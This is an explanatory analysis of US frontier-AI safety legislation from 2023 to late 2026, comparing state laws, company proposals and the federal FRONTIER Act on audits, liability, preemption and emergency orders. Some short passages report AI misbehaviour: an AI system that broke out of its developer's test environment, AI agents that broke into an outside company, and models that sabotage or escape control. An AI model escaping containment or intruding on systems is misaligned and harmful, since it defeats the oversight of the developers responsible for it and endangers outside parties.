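Companies now support audits that they would commission and pay for themselves. In 2025, when SB 813 still offered certificates, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for customers could drive standards down. The same concern applies in Illinois, where an auditor who reports many violations to the Attorney General may not get next year's contract. A developer might well prefer that arrangement to state inspection, because it could not choose or replace the state. OpenAI's stated preference for keeping technical reviews away from state agencies is consistent with this suspicion, but it also has a practical basis, since few states employ people who can evaluate a frontier model.

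Supporters can reply that companies can pay auditors without controlling them. SB 813 lets assessors charge companies market rates but prohibits payment that depends on the result, and AB 1405 adds rules on conflicts of interest. Removing the legal shield also helped, because a lenient assessment is worth less to a company that can still lose in court. Illinois sets qualifications for auditors and requires them to disclose conflicts and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but such standards hardly exist yet for AI. NYU Stern's account suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

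Bauer-Kahan defended her bill much as committee staff had defended SB 53's audits, arguing that industry should not "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). That is a good argument for outside auditors, but it doesn't settle who should pay them. Anthropic's June framework suggested government grants or a common fund, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. Neither state has adopted this. Illinois collects fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of administering the act.

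## Which company proposals did legislators leave out or reverse?

SB 53 left out only minor requests from Anthropic, such as the certificate of compliance and the right to cure. OpenAI made larger requests and had less success. No American statute has created the licensing agency that its chief executive proposed in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept other governments' safety agreements in place of the state's own rules, and the state granted a small part of the request. In 2026 the company backed an Illinois bill to shield developers from lawsuits over catastrophes, but the bill never left committee.

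### The licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency license any AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, and checks by independent experts on whether each model met them. A few days later Altman and two of his co-founders proposed an international body for future "superintelligence", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

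No state law on frontier developers requires them to get permission first, as a licence would. Suppose a company has finished a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Under Altman's plan, the company would have needed the agency's approval to go ahead. Under the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, it could have released the model at its own risk, and the Attorney General could have sued to stop it. Under the law now in force in California and the one enacted in New York, the company must publish a summary of its own assessment and may release the model if it has followed its own framework.

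In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, included a licensing regime in a short outline for a bill, but Congress did not enact it. Developers disagreed about licensing from the start. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted to build on existing regulators instead of creating a new one. State legislators had little reason to take up a plan for a federal agency, and Governor Newsom's experts steered California towards disclosure.

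OpenAI's own requests changed too. The company opposed SB 1047, although the bill's outside audits and ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk resembled parts of Altman's plan. Its letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (OpenAI, 2024), affirmed its support for federal regulation. A year later, OpenAI (2025) claimed to have "consistently argued" for consistent federal guidelines. It had consistently favored federal rules, but guidelines are weaker than the licensing in Altman's plan because a company can ignore them without losing a licence. Both documents stress keeping America's lead in AI, and the later one names China as the rival. An agency that could hold up American models but not Chinese ones would conflict with that goal, which may be why OpenAI stopped asking for one.

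By 2026 OpenAI was asking for audits and mandatory federal assessments, which revived part of Altman's plan. Anthropic had also changed its position. In 2024 it opposed letting the state penalise developers for poor precautions before any harm occurred, but in 2026 its chief executive wanted the law to require outside testing. Illinois made independent audits law the same year, but nothing connects that requirement to Altman's testimony.

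### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

While SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The company asked him to treat frontier developers as compliant with state requirements if they either signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's general-purpose AI code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government.

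OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to working with CAISI, so under the letter's terms it would have met California's requirements almost as soon as the state imposed them.

Although the letter never names SB 53, GovTech counts OpenAI and Meta among the bill's most vocal opponents. That overstates OpenAI's public position, since the company did not register as an opponent, but it fits the later report that OpenAI lobbied against the bill.

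Lehane argued that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. He warned that California might create an AI equivalent of its Environmental Quality Act, the 1970 law that OpenAI blames for making housing much harder to build. He also said that federal and international bodies could run tests that a state could not, including some that need sensitive national security information. This point is correct but has little bearing on SB 53, under which California does not test models.

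The complaint about duplication is stronger, because the EU code already requires a safety framework and incident reports, and is stricter than SB 53 on most subjects. But signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so Californians would have lost the public frameworks that were the main point of the bill. An agreement with CAISI would have replaced even less of the bill. The letter describes such an agreement as a commitment to evaluate models' national security-related capabilities, which would not replace a public framework or a whistleblower channel. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay by nomadsvagabonds, called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks whichever rules suit it best. That criticism fits the CAISI option better than the European one.

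SB 53 as enacted does contain an equivalence clause, but it differs from OpenAI's request on almost every point.

| Question | OpenAI's request, August 2025 | SB 53's equivalence clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which outside rules count? | The EU code or a similar framework, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | Federal laws, regulations or guidance that California's Office of Emergency Services has designated |
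| How strict must they be? | No stated minimum | Substantially equivalent to California's rules or stricter, and intended to deal with catastrophic risk |
| What must the developer do? | Sign | Declare that it will follow the federal rule, then follow it |
| Which state duties do they replace? | State requirements generally | Incident reporting only |
| What if the developer breaks them? | Not addressed | The breach also violates SB 53 |

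Suppose Congress required developers to report serious AI incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours. California's Office of Emergency Services could designate that law, though it would not have to. A developer could then tell the office it was using the federal route and stop reporting to California. If a large developer using that route missed the federal deadline, California's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the violation. If Congress later weakened the rule below California's standard, the office would have to withdraw the designation. The developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and obey the ban on false statements, because the Legislature put those duties in a different section of the act.

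The clause also covers federal guidance, which is normally not binding. A developer that chose to comply through federal guidance would make that guidance enforceable against itself in California. A testing agreement would not qualify, since it is not a law, regulation or guidance document. The EU code cannot qualify either because it is foreign, although it treats more events as incidents than SB 53 does and might well have been strict enough. No published document explains why legislators excluded foreign rules. They may have doubted that the state would learn about incidents reported to EU authorities, or disliked relying on a code that companies can decline to sign.

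OpenAI's letter to the governor may have prompted the clause on a federal alternative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not mention such an alternative when it summarised the bill's reporting rules and its own proposed amendments for the 16 July hearing, but its September analysis describes the clause. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists an amended text on 17 July and the next two on 2 and 5 September, about three weeks after OpenAI wrote. The governor's staff took part in the final negotiations.

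However, Newsom already cared about federal work on AI safety. His 2024 veto message cited the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was developing. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) said that overseeing these risks involved joint work with the federal government and that businesses should not face duplicative or conflicting requirements. He presented the incident-reporting route as the bill's way of addressing this. If federal standards matched or exceeded the rest of the act, legislators would have to take further action while keeping the "high bar" SB 53 had set.

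California thus accepted OpenAI's argument that a company should not have to report the same incident twice. But it did not treat another government's approval as enough, and it kept the power to decide what counted as equivalent. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as pleased that the state had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) more exactly called the provision a potential safe harbour for reporting critical safety incidents. Committee staff thought the provision might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard.

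OpenAI had more success with its request to spare smaller developers, because the September text gave frontier developers with revenues below $500 million only light duties. But Wiener and Anthropic had also wanted to protect start-ups, so OpenAI's letter was at most one influence among several. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without asking, as OpenAI had, that the EU code or a federal agreement take its place. In 2026, Illinois's SB 315 widened equivalence to include federal rules on risk mitigation and audits, but kept California's condition that the federal rules be at least as strict.

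### Immunity for catastrophes in Illinois

The two routes in OpenAI's letter reappeared six months later in an Illinois bill that offered a much more valuable benefit. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February. The bill would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

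A developer with a similar protocol could also satisfy the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements or to let a federal agency test its models. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Wired report that the company supported the bill. The pairing of the EU code with a federal testing agreement is unusual enough to suggest that the clause's drafters had seen OpenAI's letter, but the letter was public, so this does not prove that OpenAI supplied the wording.

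Someone who suffers harm can normally sue for negligence by showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a developer makes a careless mistake in a biological test and releases the model, and a terrorist uses it to make a weapon that injures 150 people. The victims could argue that a competent developer would have noticed the mistake. Under SB 3444, that argument would fail if the developer had met the bill's conditions, because the victims would have to prove recklessness or intent. The bill would have protected developers only in the worst disasters, so if the weapon had injured 60 people, the victims could have sued for negligence as usual.

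The conditions were easy to meet. Each developer would have written its own protocol and would have had to follow it only "prior to the release" of the model. Under a literal reading, a company that promised to monitor for misuse after release but neglected to could have kept its protection, unless the neglect was reckless. The bill also waived the publication conditions for a model that the developer did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework would have counted as complying in Illinois, so a company that obeyed California's SB 53 might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

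California had kept disclosure and liability separate in SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that the act imposed no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, and MultiState reported that he ended his message announcing the July 2025 amendments with "No liability". The lack of new liability was a concession to developers compared with SB 1047. But SB 53 also preserves every right and remedy under existing law, so publishing a framework does not protect a company from victims' lawsuits. SB 3444 would have given companies that protection in return for much the same documents.

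Limiting liability can be reasonable when a disaster could bankrupt any company. The federal Price-Anderson Act caps the liability of nuclear power operators, but it also requires them to carry insurance and pay into a shared fund for victims. SB 3444 contained no insurance requirement or fund, so victims who could not prove recklessness would have had no claim against the developer. Anthropic's 2024 proposal on SB 1047 took nearly the opposite approach by tying a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, not just to whether it had one.

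The two companies disagreed in Illinois too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was supporting SB 3261 instead of SB 3444. SB 3261 would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Legislators could therefore see that at least one frontier developer would accept stricter rules. The experts Fortune consulted considered SB 3444 a weak approach to corporate liability and did not expect it to pass in a state that had been a leader on AI regulation.

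SB 3444 went to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February. The Senate extended the deadline for committee action three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Its return to that committee shows only that it had missed the deadline. By mid-June it had not moved again. The Senate also sent SB 3312 back to the committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). That bill would have made large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

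The ideas in SB 3312 survived, however, in SB 315, which the House gave final approval five days later under SB 3312's title, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. SB 315 follows the structure of the California and New York laws, neither of which offers immunity in exchange for disclosure. It requires the safety documents and adds an annual audit. OpenAI supported SB 315 by the time it passed, within two months of the reports that the company was backing SB 3444.

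## Why has Congress not enacted the national law that companies ask for?

Frontier developers want Congress to set one national standard for advanced AI and to override state laws on the same subject. Congress has refused to override state laws without setting a national standard. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against suspending state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a bipartisan pair of House members all proposed federal standards, but they disagreed about how strict the standard should be and how much state law it should override. None of the proposals had become law by the start of December 2026.

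Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, in two ways. It can set a floor, as it does with the federal minimum wage, and let states go further, or it can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding their own requirements. Companies that complain about a patchwork of laws need a ceiling. If Congress set a floor requiring companies to report incidents within 15 days, for example, New York could still require reports within 72 hours.

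### Preemption without a federal standard

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government. In a letter to Governor Newsom that August, it asked California for a similar exchange.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. His allies put a version of this plan into a budget bill. It would have taken federal funding from states that kept regulating AI (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

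The Senate was probably less opposed to preemption than the 99–1 vote suggests, because senators have little reason to defend a provision that is about to fail. Blackburn later proposed a bill that combined preemption of state laws with protections for children, creative workers and conservative speech (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). She seems to have objected to giving up state laws without getting such protections in return.

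A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president cannot abolish state laws by executive order. The order relied on lawsuits and financial pressure, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained law.

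On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens" but let states enforce general laws, such as those protecting consumers. It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards. The proposal included the preemption that companies wanted, but it fitted poorly with the plans OpenAI and Anthropic published three months later, which would give a federal agency substantial new duties.

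The administration also opposed state bills directly. In February 2026 it told the Utah Senate's majority leader that HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, was "unfixable". The bill had a computing threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Utah Senate. The White House could discourage a state law without the power to preempt it, at least in a state run by its own party.

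Industry groups argue that the cost of complying with many state laws justifies preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption. The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because only a few of these laws concern frontier safety, and those of California, New York and Illinois are very similar.

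### The House draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though not their use. The federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

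According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

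Supporters of the draft included the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. But Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. Trahan therefore had to defend the preemption clause to her own party.

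The draft also covered research funding, cybersecurity, schools and job training, so a single bill might have gone to eight House committees. Its drafters split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the Science Committee had approved the bills assigned to it, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

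By then the sponsors had spent seven weeks collecting comments and had narrowed the preemption clause. The June draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. California's law on training data would probably survive. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised preemption in the June draft, supported the new bill, so the narrower clause may have won back some critics.

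Much of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from the state laws it would displace. It takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's SB 53, with cyber weapons added, and requires safety frameworks to cover nearly the same subjects. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents starts, as in New York, when a developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, and private companies must disclose who owns 5 per cent or more of them. The yearly compliance audit covers the same points as the one in Illinois. The bill defines incidents more broadly than SB 53, because it counts the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt.

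### Four proposals compared

OpenAI and Anthropic also published national proposals in June. OpenAI's blueprint is dated 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The two could hardly have based their 269-page draft on it, though they could have heard the company's ideas earlier. Anthropic followed its June framework with a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October.

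| Subject | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Large frontier developers and the most capable models; no figures | Models above 10^25 operations, if the developer has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Frontier developers' most powerful models |
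| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit, federal tests before release, periodic technical assessments | Independent evaluator publishes a review of the developer's risk report | Yearly compliance audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | None | Yes, by one of several methods | Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order | Federal judge can issue an order if the department asks for one |
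| Preemption | Of state laws on the same risks, once a federal framework exists | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Of new state duties on transparency, audits and incidents | Of the same kinds of duty, plus state orders suspending a model |

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a framework and commission audits. This tier covers developers that have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" developer, which needs a licensed verifier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending.

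The choice of measure matters most for unusual companies. Suppose a start-up trains a model above 10^26 operations, earns $40 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI, spread evenly over three years. It would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but would have only light duties in California. Anthropic's framework would not cover it, because its revenue and yearly spending are both too low. A software company with $20 billion in revenue that had spent only $300 million on AI would have full duties in California and light ones under the FRONTIER Act.

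The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover more of them without a new law.

The FRONTIER Act, unlike the Illinois law, separates two outside checks. An ordinary auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while a licensed verifier assesses whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough, so a company could pass the audit and fail the assessment. The bill's test for the assessment is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is.

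Verifiers would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the verifier another week to judge whether that was enough. A summary would become public. The penalties in this part of the bill cover failing to hire, cooperate with or answer a verifier. They don't explicitly cover ignoring its advice, although the Under Secretary would write rules on when companies must take corrective action. To win a lawsuit against a verifier over a catastrophe, an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing" evidence. This protects verifiers, unlike the shield that California removed from SB 813, which protected developers.

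The Under Secretary would have to find that a verifier was independent of the AI industry before licensing it. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A company could still look for the most lenient licensed verifier, but that verifier would risk losing its licence and, with it, its business.

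OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois, with technical assessments by organisations that CAISI, the federal testing centre, would certify. CAISI would also test the most capable models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty. This would keep a small agency from delaying releases, but companies could avoid the test whenever Congress underfunded the agency.

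OpenAI and Anthropic have differed on whether the government should be able to block a model. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments", leaving that decision to the developer. In 2023, Altman had proposed a licensing agency that could have refused permission. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced its June framework, called for the government to be able to block or deter dangerous models, with powers beyond those in existing law and the bills then in Congress.

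The framework lists enforcement options without choosing among them. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency might be able to do this on its own authority, or it might have to sue first. One proposed safeguard would let the agency act only on specified violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Examples include a missing report or an independent evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe.

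Seven weeks after the June draft, the FRONTIER Act included emergency orders that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's call for such a power may have contributed, but other advocates wanted one too. In the sponsors' announcement, Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The emergency provisions are many pages long, so the sponsors had probably begun drafting them before that incident.

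According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could request a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

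OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety once a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that OpenAI's blueprint depends on tests, measurements and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Congress could abolish state laws in a day, but a working federal system would take years to build. If the framework counts as "in place" once Congress passes the law, there could be a period with little effective regulation. That gap would mostly disappear if preemption waited until the tests and assessors were working.

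The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. Its requirements for safety frameworks and compliance audits would generally take effect a year after enactment, and its requirements for verifiers a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with enough capacity. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but wanted state laws to remain in force until their replacements were ready.

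OpenAI and Anthropic both propose that obeying a federal law should not excuse developers from responsibility for harm. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors". It was published less than two months after reports that the company was backing the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444. Anthropic's framework more specifically proposes that compliance should not create immunity or even a presumption against liability under state law.

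### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC to order the model stopped.

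If an evaluator found that a model already on sale could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, both bills would give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then suspend the model, and the company could challenge the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay on sale until the department had prepared and won a case, unless the company withdrew the model voluntarily.

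The judge would not have to give any weight to the department's findings or the evaluator's. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that anyway, since the department's whole case would rest on it, but listing only the harms of suspension favours the company.

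Critics also attacked the rules for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same payment rule for its ordinary compliance auditors, but it requires verifiers to get a licence that they can lose. Hashim adds that Anthropic's draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators.

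That omission is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own framework. In June Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It wanted the government to publish standards for evaluators and consider licensing them, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

The draft's preemption clause made the inconsistency worse. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime met or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". The draft would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents but was weaker than the framework on evaluators, so it did not meet the company's own condition. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* compared the draft with another statement from June, that without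 a strong federal law "states should retain full authority to legislate".

The court requirement is less clearly a reversal, because the June framework had listed it as one possible safeguard against government overreach. But the framework had also suggested letting the agency act provisionally in an imminent emergency, with a court deciding later whether the order should stand. It had also referred to "significant" risk, a lower bar. The draft's "imminent" risk standard is closer to the FRONTIER Act's, but under the draft a judge decides first.

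Calvin argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. No current law gives a federal agency a general power to suspend models for catastrophic risk, but the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so and bar every other federal department from acting.

The FRONTIER Act would also take similar powers from other federal bodies, by making the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had a particular reason to want such a limit, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A judge is a sensible protection against a government that might misuse safety powers to punish a company. But speed matters more when the danger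 is imminent, and the FRONTIER Act's short orders and fast hearings also offer some protection.

The blogger thezvi, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone. Anthropic's history that year makes this plausible but doesn't show what the company intended. A spokesperson said that the draft reflected the June proposals and let the government block or deter dangerous releases.

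Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both comparisons are fair, because OpenAI's blueprint contains no power to block a model, and the FRONTIER Act's power to do so is stronger than the draft's. Hashim said the draft had better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and the use of AI to automate AI research.

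Within days, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised lawmakers it would rewrite the wording. Hashim understood Cimino to mean that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Clearer wording could limit which state laws the bill displaced, but it would not give the Commerce Department more power or set standards for evaluators.

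### Companies copying statutes

The 2026 proposals also show legislators influencing companies. In a footnote, Anthropic's June framework recommends SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk over the company's own 2025 definition. The October draft would override much of the law that Wiener and his colleagues wrote, but it uses that law's figures of 50 people and $1 billion in a central definition.

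The same framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Anthropic may have taken this deadline from California's law, but it had asked for the same deadline in 2024. The 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident or has facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. New York's law also uses that phrase, but SB 53 and Anthropic's 2025 proposal do not, so New York's legislators are a likely source.

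Anthropic's federal proposal departs from some of the states' choices. It revives two requests that California refused in 2025: a regular certificate of compliance and a named officer responsible for the safety framework. Companies would now send the certificate to a federal agency instead of posting it on a public website. The proposal also counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if no one is injured, whereas SB 53 requires an injury.

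OpenAI borrowed more generally. Its blueprint names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the foundation for a federal law, and its minimum requirements largely summarise theirs. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, but by June 2026 it was asking Congress to build on it. Companies have a practical reason to do this, because a developer that has already organised its work around California's definitions would pay less to comply with a federal law that used them too.

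### After the November elections

In September Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He expected OpenAI to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not endorse the FRONTIER Act by name. Congress then left for the elections, in which Democrats won majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

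On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to a floor, so the federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protected the public more. If New York later cut its reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24, the July bill would probably block the change, but Trahan's version would allow it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

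A federal floor would require someone to decide which laws are more protective. If Congress required a thorough assessment every six months and a state required a brief check every month, a company could sue over whether the state's rule still applied, because it would be stricter about frequency but weaker about substance. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists this among the unresolved questions. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

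Companies would gain much less from a federal floor than from a ceiling, because they would take on new federal duties and states could still add to them. OpenAI wants a single framework for frontier safety, which a floor cannot guarantee. Anthropic's June position fits Trahan's change more easily, because it wanted any doubt about preemption resolved in favour of the states. But even Anthropic would have let Congress displace state rules in areas that a strong federal law covered.

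The Democratic majorities are also too small to pass a law without Republican help. Democrats have 56 votes in the Senate, where ending debate normally takes 60, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Trump's White House still wants a light national standard and broad preemption. If Trahan offers a stricter standard and weaker preemption, she may satisfy the Democrats who rejected the June draft but lose the Republicans whose votes she needs.

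Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take office in January 2027 will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced. It would then compete with stricter proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions bills to ban the release of superintelligent AI until a federal safety agency exists, and to require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The firm expects bipartisan interest but thinks divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

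Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and each could pass its own version of SB 53 or SB 315 while Congress is still negotiating a national law. Wiener, who won a seat in the House, wants federal transparency requirements, independently verified safety standards, fines for breaking them and protection for whistleblowers.

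## Has writing company practice into law changed what companies do?

SB 53 has made it harder for a developer to stop publishing a safety framework, as Anthropic predicted in 2025, but it has not kept companies from weakening their promises. In the law's first year, AI agents broke into an outside company, and the state concluded that their developer did not have to report the break-in.

### What Anthropic published

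On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that sabotage the company's work or escape its control. It sorts models into tiers by ability and explains how Anthropic protects their weights and responds to incidents.

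Anthropic wrote that the document reflected practices it had followed for years. Unlike the company's July 2025 blueprint, it covers cyberattacks, which SB 53 counts among catastrophic risks. The law may have prompted the addition, but Anthropic had other reasons to make it. Its policy manager Kyla Guru told legislators in August 2026, in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, that two years earlier the company was already testing models' hacking abilities before every release.

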